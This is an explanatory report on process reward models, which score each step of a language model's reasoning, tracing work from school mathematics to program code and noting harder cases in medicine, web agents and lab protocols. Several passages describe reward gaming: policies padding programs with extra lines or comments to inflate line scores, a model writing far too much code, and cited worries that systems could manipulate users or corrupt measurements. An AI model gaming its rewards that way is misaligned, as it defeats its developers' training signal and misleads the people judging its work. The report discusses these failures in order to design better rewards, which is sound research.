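# Step-level supervision of AI reasoning beyond mathematics: code, science, medicine and agents

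## Step-level feedback, and what made mathematics the easy case

Language models, the AI systems that answer questions by writing text, usually work through a hard problem in written steps before they commit to an answer. Developers training or checking a model can mark only the answer, which is called outcome supervision, or every step, which is called process supervision. Researchers developed process supervision on school and competition mathematics and have since applied it to other subjects. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems for program code, medical reasoning and web navigation, among others. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results hold for those models but may not carry over to the much stronger systems of late 2026.

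Take a small problem. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives 18 pens to its library and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pens does each class get? Suppose a model writes:

1. Five boxes of 12 pens make 60 pens.
2. After the library takes its 18, 48 pens remain.
3. Sharing 48 pens among 6 classes gives 8 pens each.
4. Each class gets 8 pens.

The right answer is 7, because 60 − 18 is 42. Outcome feedback gives all four lines a single mark, "wrong", while process feedback locates the error in line 2. Line 3 is harder to mark because the division is correct but uses a wrong number. Research groups have marked such lines differently.

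Nobody can mark by hand every line that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to do the marking. The model that writes the steps is the policy; the one that scores them is the reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether results were right and gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training objective for a PRM, a penalty summed over the steps:

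L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and rᵢ is the PRM's score between 0 and 1. The penalty for a score of 0.9 is about 0.11 if the step was good and 2.30 if it was bad, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The ORM's penalty has the same form, with one label and one score. The results of training therefore depend heavily on where the labels yᵢ come from.

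### The first experiments

Training a model to choose among answers predates step labels. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a "verifier" to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. This procedure is now called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples.

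*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect, so line 3 of the pens solution would be labelled incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The step labels made little difference to final answers. With the same policy, the error rate was 14.8% with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM.

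Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, and here the methods differed. The lowest rate was 12.4% among models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, starting from a few worked examples, and 3.8% among process-based methods. In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly finds that he needs 12 masks for two days, but its reasoning includes the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

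More surprisingly, the ORM's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warned that this result might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a good answer. In other fields, they pointed out, a system could get better results by behaving badly, for example by manipulating its users into reporting greater satisfaction.

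In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison between process reward models (PRMs) and outcome reward models (ORMs), using a stronger model based on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. Paid labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, so later steps got no label. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. With 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent examinations in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer 61.3%.

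Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was not clean, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. They therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the supervision. Process supervision did better at every quantity of data. Human labels for so many solutions would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels, and the results depend on how well it imitated a human marker. Lightman and colleagues saw no real conflict with the DeepMind result. In their data too, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision performed about equally well, and process supervision moved ahead with more step labels. They said it was unknown whether any of these findings held outside mathematics.

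Interest in step labels came partly from a worry about work whose results nobody can check. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, written in 2022 for the research organisation Ought. For long-range forecasts, policy decisions or theoretical research, outcome data arrive late or never, but people may still be able to judge the pieces of the work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected that a capable system trained on measured results would eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Uesato and colleagues pointed out that this kind of supervision requires someone who understands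 the steps. A developer can optimise a chip layout against measured power consumption without knowing how to lay out a chip, but judging the design decisions takes an expert.

### Labels without people

Expert time was the obstacle even in mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, got round it with what are now called rollout labels. They cut a solution after a given step, let a model finish it N times, and compared each final answer with the known one. The hard label is 1 if at least one of the N attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share that succeeds:

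soft label = (number of correct completions) / N

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step. If the completions start after line 1 of the pens solution, perhaps seven of the eight reach 7, which would give a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. If they start after line 2, all eight will probably reuse the 48, which would make both labels 0.

This scheme doesn't need people to mark steps, but, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, it still needs a known final answer. Its labels also estimate the chance of success from a given step onward, whereas Lightman's labellers judged whether the step itself was right. Liu and colleagues call the chance of success "value" and the correctness of the step "reward", and observe that a logically correct step need not have the higher chance of success.

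An example in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) shows how a correct step can get a bad label. A small model had to compute 3x, then 2y, then their sum, for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. It got the first product wrong by 100 and the second right, and its sum was off by the same 100. If a completer continues the solution from any point after the first line, and builds on that line without correcting it, it will miss the correct total. The second product then gets the same bad label as the first.

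### From step scores to a chosen answer

A PRM returns several scores for one solution, and choosing between solutions takes one number. The rule that produces it is called aggregation. With step scores r₁ to r_k, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, use three such rules:

- minimum: A = min(r₁, …, r_k)
- last: A = r_k
- average: A = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

Suppose a PRM scores each line of the pens solution separately. It gives line 2 a low score and the other lines high scores. A second solution reaches the correct answer, 7, but its clumsier wording earns middling scores on every line.

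| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 8 (wrong) | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Answer 7 (right) | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Best-of-2 keeps the right solution when it ranks solutions by their minimum score, but the wrong one when it uses the last score or the average. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which also favours the right solution here (0.18 against 0.07) but slightly penalises long solutions. The choice barely mattered on their own test, where the product achieved 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%.

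The way step scores are combined matters more when the labels come from rollouts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the last score worked best for PRMs with rollout labels, while the minimum and the product suited PRMs with labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Rollout labels train a PRM to forecast the final result, so the last score is the forecast based on the most steps. With the other labels, each score is the probability that one step is right, so a single bad step should be enough to give the whole solution a low score.

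Two other selection rules count answers. Majority voting samples N solutions and keeps the most frequent final answer, with no reward model at all. Weighted majority voting adds up the aggregated scores of all solutions that share an answer and keeps the answer with the largest total:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ A(S), summed over the solutions S that end in a

Suppose three solutions end in 8, with minimum scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, and two end in 7, with minimum scores of 0.60 and 0.50. A plain vote picks 8, but a vote weighted by these scores picks 7, by 1.10 to 0.35.

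Majority voting takes little compute and is hard to beat. When Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 66.2%. A PRM trained on their rollout labels reached 65.9%, and one trained on PRM800K reached 64.9%. A 7-billion-parameter PRM pulled ahead, at 67.6%, only after they discarded every example on which the rollouts and a language-model judge disagreed about where the error was. But both voting rules need answers that a program can match, which is possible for numbers but not for treatment plans.

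### What mathematics supplied

All of this relied on four properties of mathematical problems. A program can check the answer, and a reader can judge a step from the text alone. An error usually persists to the end of the solution. Finally, an experimenter can easily restart a solution from any step.

None of the four properties holds perfectly. Final answers in GSM8K are whole numbers, so they are trivial to check, but solutions like the one about the face masks still pass. Zhang and colleagues read through solutions with correct answers and found flawed steps in a substantial share, which rose with the difficulty of the problems. Still, the properties held well enough for researchers to use them. Because errors persist, Lightman and colleagues could stop labelling at the first one and lose little. Persistence also makes rollout labelling faster, through a method that *An Efficient and Precise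 Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits to OmegaPRM. The method tests the middle of a failed solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on, so sixteen steps need four tests instead of sixteen. The search goes wrong if a solution can recover from an error halfway through. Restarting a solution partway takes little effort because the whole state of the work is the question plus the lines written so far, which are easy to copy.

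Like mathematics, program code has results that can be checked. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. For this reason *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, groups code with mathematics and contrasts both with ordinary textual reasoning, where errors are matters of meaning and often ambiguous. But a single line of code can be hard to judge by reading. For example, a line might find the latest of several dates by comparing them as text, which relies on every month having two digits. If the data contain "2025-9-30", the program ranks it after "2025-10-01" and reports the wrong date without any error message. Tests that use only two-digit months will miss this silent error.

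Rollout labels can still be useful in this field. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied them to a model's reasoning as it writes tests that expose bugs. When people reviewed 450 of the labels, they changed 46, about one in ten. The reviewers were correcting existing labels, so agreement was probably higher than it would have been if they had labeled the reasoning independently.

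Judging a step of clinical reasoning usually takes medical knowledge that is not in the text. A model might write of a patient with chest pain, "The pain is worse on breathing in, which rules out a heart attack," and diagnose pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs. The diagnosis may well be right, but the step is wrong, because such pain makes a heart attack less likely without excluding it. Checking a correct diagnosis would not reveal the error, and applying the same rule to the next patient could be fatal. Doctors also cannot treat one patient eight times from the same moment to see how often the outcome is good.

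A web agent can correct its own mistakes. An agent booking a train ticket might pick the wrong date, see the wrong timetable, then go back and fix the date. A marker who fails every step after the first mistake would fail this successful booking. Restarting from the middle of a task is also harder on the web. To finish the task eight times from the ninth click, an experimenter must restore the site each time to its state at that click, with the same basket and the same free seats. If the ninth click was a payment, it may be impossible to undo.

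Laboratory protocols differ from mathematics in how an early error affects later steps. In *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking biological protocols, an early error does not automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong, and one protocol can have several separately marked errors. For example, the centrifuge speed in step 5 may still be correct even if the incubation temperature in step 2 is wrong. Labels that stop at the first error would not record which later steps are correct.

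Outside mathematics, researchers disagree about what makes a step correct. One view, which follows the logic of rollouts, is that a step is correct if the task can still be completed from it. For code, some judge a piece of a program by running it. Some who work on scientific reasoning want every step checked with tools and data, and in medicine one view is that each step must agree with medical evidence. Many builders of agents consider an action good if it brings the goal closer. Others write down criteria or subgoals and judge the steps against those. Some would judge whole answers instead of steps.

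## The view that a step is correct if the task can still be completed from it

Rollout labels began in mathematics as a cheap replacement for human markers. Some researchers have since applied the idea behind them to program code, counting a step as correct if someone continuing from it can still finish the task.

This definition suits code because it needs only a final test, and most programming exercises come with unit tests. It would be hard to write rules for what makes a good line, since programmers solve the same problem in many ways and a line such as `total = 0` is neither right nor wrong until one sees what follows. A reader might mark down an unusual opening, but the definition counts it as correct if a program that starts this way passes the tests.

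In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), at ByteDance and Oregon State University, used such labels to train a PRM to score every line of a program. They wanted these scores for reinforcement learning, in which a policy writes many programs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the only reward is for passing all the unit tests, the policy learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail.

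### Searching for the line where completion fails

Dai and colleagues used hard rollout labels: the part of a program before a cut counted as correct if any of up to 20 completions by the policy passed all the unit tests. Their programs averaged about 16 lines, so checking every line this way could take more than 300 completions per program. To save effort, they borrowed the binary search that OmegaPRM had used in mathematics:

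1. Start with a search range that covers the whole program.
2. Cut after the middle line of the range, rounding down, and let the policy complete the program until one attempt passes or 20 have failed.
3. If an attempt passes, continue with the lines after the cut. If all 20 fail, note the line before the cut as the earliest known failure and continue with the lines above it.
4. When no lines are left in the range, give +1 to every line before the earliest known failure, and −1 to that line and everything after it.

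The example has five lines. The first cut falls after line 3, and one of the completions passes, so the search moves to lines 4 and 5. The next cut falls after line 4, and all 20 completions fail. No untested line remains before line 4, so the search ends with the labels +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. It uses at most 40 completions instead of 100.

The policy never tried to continue from line 5, so its −1 was inferred. The inference would be valid if the policy always found a working completion when one existed. Any way of finishing the program from line 5 is also a way of finishing it from line 4, with line 5 as the first line added, so if the first four lines can't lead to a working program, neither can the first five. But a real policy with 20 attempts can miss a completion that works. Line 5 might be the one difficult line that the policy usually gets wrong, in which case the policy would be more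 likely to succeed from line 5 than from line 4.

### Results with two small models

Dai and colleagues used the PRM in two ways. In the first, it added a reward at the end of each line:

reward = R_tests + λ · R_PRM

Training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting version. The weight λ on the line scores was 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed, so the line scores mattered mainly when the tests gave no reward. In the second use, the PRM initialized the value function, a network that predicts during training how much reward a half-written program will earn. A rollout label is already a rough prediction of this kind.

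The policies were Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with about 7 billion parameters, and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size. The scores below are the percentages of problems that each policy solved in a single attempt. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench contains competition problems.

| Policy and training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
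| Qwen2.5-7B, unit tests only | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| with PRM as starting value function | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| with line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| with both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite, unit tests only | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| with PRM as starting value function | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| with line rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| with both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using the PRM both to initialise the value function and to give line rewards beat training on unit tests alone in all six comparisons, but the margins are small. Qwen's gain of 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench amounts to about 16 of the 612 problems. Most of that gain (2.1 points) also appeared when the PRM only initialised the value function, without giving line rewards. For Doubao-Lite, initialisation alone did not change the LiveCodeBench score, while line rewards added 0.7 points.

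Scores on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems barely changed. With both uses of the PRM, Qwen's score went from 1.4% to 1.7% and Doubao-Lite's from 1.7% to 1.6%. One would expect this from labels that depend on the policy finishing the task, because a policy that almost never solves a problem produces few successful completions to learn from.

The PRM helped consistently when responses were longer than 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but its effect on shorter responses was neutral or slightly negative. Dai and colleagues suspected that on short programs the PRM acts like a biased outcome model and adds little, because the policy has already explored such problems well.

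These models were weak even for 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 40.7% on the same LiveCodeBench problems without this training. Research on code PRMs has since moved to stronger policies and to agents that work on whole software projects, with mixed results.

### Extra lines and extra comments

Adding up line scores invites a simple trick. If each line of a ten-line program scores 0.9, the line rewards total 9. Ten more harmless lines bring the total to 18 without making the program any better. Dai and colleagues saw that policies could exploit the PRM and divided each line's score by the number of lines T:

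R_PRM(line m) = (1/T) × the PRM's score for the program up to line m

The ten-line and the twenty-line program now both earn 0.9.

The policy could also cheat by adding comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. A comment can't break anything, so if the policy could complete the program before adding one, it still can afterward, and the comment is labeled +1. Suppose a program has four sound lines, labeled +1, followed by four bad ones, labeled −1. Its average label is 0. If the policy inserts twelve comments above the first bad line, sixteen of the twenty lines are labeled +1, and the average rises to 0.6. Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a label of 0, which brings the average back to 0.

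Their formula still leaves a small incentive to pad programs with comments. A program with two sound lines and six bad ones averages −0.5. Adding twelve neutral comments raises the average to −0.2, because T, the line count, rises from 8 to 20 while the total stays the same. Excluding comments from the line count would remove this incentive.

*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to fill in one line of an existing project. The reward for a correct first line also applied to everything the model wrote after it, and the model wrote far too much. The remedy was a strict length-based reward.

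Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of extra lines in *BoostAPR*, a system for repairing bugs. One reward model scores the whole repair, and a second divides this score among the edited lines in shares that add up to one, so writing more lines only splits the same reward further. The whole-repair score can still be wrong, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

### What the label measures

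A more basic difficulty is that a rollout label depends on the model that completes the task. Suppose the beginning of a program is sound, but the model finishes the program correctly only 5% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would then all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the sound beginning would get the label −1.

| Chance that one completion passes | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|
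| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

Binary search makes this kind of mistake worse. If all 20 completions from line 8 of a sixteen-line program happen to fail, lines 8 to 16 all get −1 and the search moves to earlier lines, so it never finds the real error in, say, line 14. The opposite mistake also occurs. A beginning that nearly always leads to failure can get the same +1 as one that nearly always works, because one lucky success in 20 is enough.

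Dai and colleagues give an example of the first kind of mistake. The task was to find the shortest string that appears in none of the listed dangerous passwords. The search gave −1 to the line `def generate_strong_password():`, which only opens a new function, and to the next line, which sets the password to "a". A competent programmer could finish the program from either point. The trained PRM, which had not seen this program, scored the two lines at +0.87 and +0.93 and first gave a negative score to the line after them. So training on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

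More completions would also reduce the noise. If each attempt from a sound beginning has a 5% chance of success, about 59 attempts bring the chance of wrongly rejecting that beginning below 5%. But the labels would still depend on the completer's ability, however many attempts it made. With a perfect completer, the definition taken literally would count almost every line as correct, because in most programming languages later code can ignore or replace what came before. Given a botched function, a perfect programmer could write a correct one below it and call that instead. A program can nearly always be saved unless it has already crashed, printed something wrong or entered an endless loop. The labels are therefore informative only because real completers can't always recover from a mistake.

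In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to this view, arguing that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't change with the model that continues from it. They compared rollout labels from seven models with human labels for mathematical solutions. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and larger models did no better. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%. Weak models fail after correct steps, and strong models repair earlier mistakes, so the mistaken steps are labelled correct. When a language model removed the completions that had succeeded by correcting the step being labelled, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

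Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, also working on mathematics, found that completers tended to place the first error too early on problems that they seldom solved. They proposed to correct for the completer's ability:

corrected label = min(success rate from this step / success rate from the start, 1)

If a weak model solves a problem 10% of the time and its success rate is still 10% after a given step, the step's corrected label is 1. A strong model whose rate stays at 80% gives the step the same label. Without the correction, the step would get 0.1 from the weak model and 0.8 from the strong one. The ratio is reliable only if the model completing the solution solves the problem reasonably often, and Ding and colleagues discarded problems on which it did not.

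Dai and colleagues had already found that whether the PRM helped could depend on its training data. They sorted programs into those that passed at once, those that failed but had a beginning from which the search found a passing completion ("revised"), and those for which it found no such beginning. Doubao-Lite scored 28.2% on LiveCodeBench when trained without a PRM. Using a PRM trained on all the data lowered the score to 26.9%, while using one trained only on the revised programs, less than half the data, raised it to 29.8%.

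Their explanation was that a PRM learns little beyond memorisation from problems on which every program passes or every program fails. The policy's limits may be another reason, because when it can't solve a problem at all, every line of code gets −1, including the one that correctly reads the input. Dropping these problems helped only partly, raising the score to 27.8%.

Defenders of rollout labels can argue that, for training, labels should measure the policy's own chance of success, since a correct but very difficult opening is a poor choice for a model that can't complete it. This defence works when the completer and the policy in training are the same model at about the same stage. Partly for this reason, Dai and colleagues sampled programs from four stages of an earlier training run. The defence is weaker when one model's labels are used to judge another model's work. *Before They Can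 Solve* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to rank models by their success rates when they continue from fixed points in coding agents' runs. Because every model continues from the same points, differences in success rate reflect the completer's ability.

### Labels from altered lines and failed tests

One way to avoid the completer is to start from a program that already works. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, took reference solutions from MBPP and labelled every line in them as positive. A stronger model then rewrote single lines, either changing what the line did (a mutation) or trying to keep its function while changing its form (a refactoring). Ye and colleagues put each new line back into the original program, ran the tests, and labelled the line positive if the program passed and negative if it failed. Each label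 requires one rewritten line and one round of tests, rather than 20 attempts at the rest of the program.

Here the label depends on the reference solution instead. Suppose the original program stores names in a list and later reads the third name. If a rewritten line stores them in an unordered set, the program will fail, even though the set could have worked with a different ending. Such a line is incompatible with the reference but not necessarily wrong. The method also needs a working solution to start from, which a developer won't have for problems that no model can yet solve.

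The policy in this experiment was very small, with 770 million parameters. Reinforcement learning with process supervision raised the share of MBPP test problems it solved within 80 attempts from 60.3% to 63.8%, a gain of three or four problems on a test set of 100. Its single-attempt score rose from 18.0% to 18.7%. A policy trained with a simple outcome model scored higher in a single attempt, at 20.1%, but lower with 80 attempts, at 57.9%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the outcome model was biased towards faulty code and misjudged some correct programs.

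Li and colleagues label edited lines of code using the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when a test failed. They label edits on the path to the failure negative and unrelated edits neutral. If a repair passes, they label every edit positive, including edits that did nothing useful. Of 9,248 labels from failing repairs, 62% came from a direct match with the trace, 27% came from a rougher match with a function, and 11% were uniform fallback labels because the repair could not be applied. Li and colleagues call the labels noisy and credit most of their gain in accuracy to the score for the whole repair. Dividing that score among lines mainly helped with unfamiliar test sets and made training more efficient.

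### Functions as steps

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, kept rollout labels but applied them to functions instead of lines. They considered a single line too small to be a meaningful step, and a long program can have hundreds of lines. They prompt the policy to divide its program into functions, with the main function first and a short description at the top of each. A main function that lays out the plan gives a completer something definite to work from, which a program cut off mid-loop may not.

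They also tried to repair the labels by giving each rollout label an adjustable correction. They tuned these corrections using the test results of finished programs, which are far more certain than estimates of whether an unfinished program could have passed. In each round, the PRM takes one training step on the corrected labels and then predicts those results. Where its predictions are wrong, the method shifts the corrections in the direction that would have made the predictions more accurate. Over many rounds, labels that make these predictions worse should lose their influence.

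Zhang and colleagues used the PRM to choose among eight programs and did not train a policy with it. Their strongest policy was o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, it scored 77.1% on its own, 78.1% with an existing PRM that treats lines as steps, 79.4% with an outcome model and 80.9% with FunPRM. It solved about 101 problems on its own, 104 with the outcome model and 106 with FunPRM. Removing either the label correction or the division into functions from FunPRM reduced the total to 105.

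The o4-mini results cover too few problems to show that either idea works. FunPRM also came first with four weaker policies on 454 LiveCodeBench problems and on a second benchmark, which is better evidence. On the 454 problems, it beat the outcome model by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Some hard problems have solutions with only one function, and a PRM that treats functions as steps gives these solutions a single score, as an outcome model does.

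### What line scores add when the tests are good

Dai and colleagues concede that checking steps is less useful in code than in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through bad steps. They think a program that passes several unit tests is unlikely to be wrong, so checking its lines adds little. The remaining benefit is that frequent rewards help during training.

The extent of this concession depends on the quality of the tests. Ye and colleagues found that for some MBPP problems, programs still passed every test after an error was deliberately inserted, and they had to write additional tests before they could trust their labels. Weak tests don't make rollout labels more useful, however, because if a wrong completion passes, the lines leading up to it get a good label.

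It is also unclear how much denser the signal becomes. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to training with a certain kind of PRM. When several answers share a beginning, their average result acts as a rollout label for that beginning, so a policy trained this way on final results alone already gets some step-level information. Dai and colleagues compared their PRM with a different method, PPO, so their gains might be smaller against GRPO.

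The evidence that extra rewards help is better for coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. *FLARE* (2026) describes two training runs that differed only in the reward. One used the final test result, and the other added step scores from a generative reward model. The second did better on all four benchmarks, on which the first averaged 37.8%. The step scores came from the reward model's judgement, not from rollouts, and training combined them into one number for each attempt at a task before updating the policy. Each attempt therefore got a more finely graded reward, but the update did not credit individual steps.

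Other attempts to score agents' steps have gone less well. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), the average step reward was almost the same for tasks the agent solved (0.489) as for tasks it failed (0.482). *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) presents a system that estimates from a partial run whether the final tests will pass. Its average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, even though the 500 runs and their final results were the same. If an agent were rewarded for each rise in this score, it would be rewarded just for taking more steps. The system is still useful for comparing runs of equal length, as its developers recommend.

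The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises developers to base rewards on running the code wherever tests exist, and to use process rewards only as a supplement consistent with the final result. The experiments with rollout labels support this advice. The labels can speed up learning on problems that a policy sometimes solves, but help little on problems that it never solves.

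## The view that a piece of code is correct if running it shows so

On this view, a piece of code is correct if it does what it should when it runs. Code can run in pieces, so a developer can often check a piece directly, by calling one function with a chosen input or by stopping the program halfway and looking at its variables. Unlike a rollout label for a line of code, this check doesn't depend on a model finishing the program, but someone has to know what the piece should do.

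The six-line program below should return the longest word in a list, or the first of them if several are equally long.

```
1  def longest_word(words):
2      best = ""
3      for w in words:
4          if len(w) >= len(best):
5              best = w
6      return best
```

Given "red", "blue" and "pink", it should return "blue", but it returns "pink". A unit test reports only this mismatch. An execution trace also records the variables along the way:

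| After | w | best |
|---|---|---|
| line 2 | | "" |
| line 5, first pass | "red" | "red" |
| line 5, second pass | "blue" | "blue" |
| line 5, third pass | "pink" | "pink" |

On the third pass, "pink" replaces "blue" even though the words are equally long, so the fault is in line 4, where `>=` should be `>`. More formally, *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) divides a program into blocks, each with one entry and one exit. The trace lists each block B and the values V of the variables before it runs: B¹, V¹, B², V² and so on to the end.

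To see from the trace that the third pass is wrong, a reader has to know that the first of two equally long words should win. If the input is only "red" and "blue", the program returns the right word and every row of the trace looks fine.

### Running every attempt

An early system built on this view, from December 2024, treats each complete attempt at a program as a step. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, call it Outcome Refining Process Supervision (ORPS). It trains nothing and works as a search:

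1. The model writes several candidates, each with some reasoning and a program.
2. A computer runs every program on unit tests and measures how many it passes, how fast it runs, and how long and complicated the code is.
3. The same model reads these measurements, writes a critique of the candidate and gives it a score.
4. The search keeps the candidates with the highest combined scores, and the model tries to improve on them in the next round.

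The combined score is a weighted sum, with weights α and β that add up to 1:

step score = α · critique score + β · measured score

Because speed counts, a program that passes its tests by trying every possibility can rank below one that uses a more efficient method. Yu and colleagues wanted the search to switch to a more efficient method, whereas earlier systems mostly repaired the program they already had.

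ORPS was tested on LBPP, a set of 162 hard programming problems, and on the easier HumanEval and MBPP. The tests for step 2 came either from the model or from the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of LBPP problems solved.

| Model | One attempt | Best-of-N | ORPS, model's own tests | ORPS, benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 32.7 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
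| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.1 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 88.9 |

Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.9% across the three benchmarks. This matches the average gain over a single attempt, in percentage points, when ORPS uses the benchmark's tests. Those tests also decide the final score, so the search can continue until its code passes them. When ORPS uses the model's own tests instead, the average gain is 9.0 points. On MBPP, ORPS with the model's own tests did worse than best-of-N for all five models, though sometimes only slightly, and worse than a single attempt for the two Qwen models.

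Removing code execution lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on LBPP from 59.9% to 43.8%, while removing the written reasoning lowered it by only 4.3 points. Yu and colleagues also replaced the self-critique with trained PRMs that scored each line of reasoning. With a budget of 100 model calls, ORPS solved 64.2% of the problems, compared with 35.8% for a PRM trained on GPT-4o labels and 42.0% for one trained on human-checked labels. Yu and colleagues conclude that specially trained PRMs are unnecessary for code. But there were only 13,644 GPT-4o labels and 836 human-checked ones, while PRM800K has 800,000, so the experiment is weak evidence about PRMs trained on plenty of good data.

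CodePRM, also from 2025, kept the trained PRM and trained it on execution results. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as reasoning steps paired with code and a record of whether the code passed. Here too, the labels can only be as good as the tests. The PRM learns to score the reasoning steps, and in use it finds faulty ones so that the model can correct them.

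### When a model writes its own tests

In a unit test, the expected output is harder to write than the input. Chen and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to write ten tests for each exercise in HumanEval and MBPP, and checked them against known solutions. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrote a valid input 97.6% of the time and a correct output 89.8% of the time. All ten outputs were correct for only 59.2% of the exercises. Asking for twenty tests reduced this to 48.2%, partly because the additional tests covered more difficult edge cases.

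They then had each model repair its own programs over two rounds. In one condition, the feedback was only that the program had failed. In another, it also included the input, the expected output and the actual output. In a third, it was only a trace of the program on the test inputs, with no expected outputs and no verdict. The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct on HumanEval+, which checks the HumanEval exercises with many more tests.

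| Model | Before repair | Correct tests, details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, details | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

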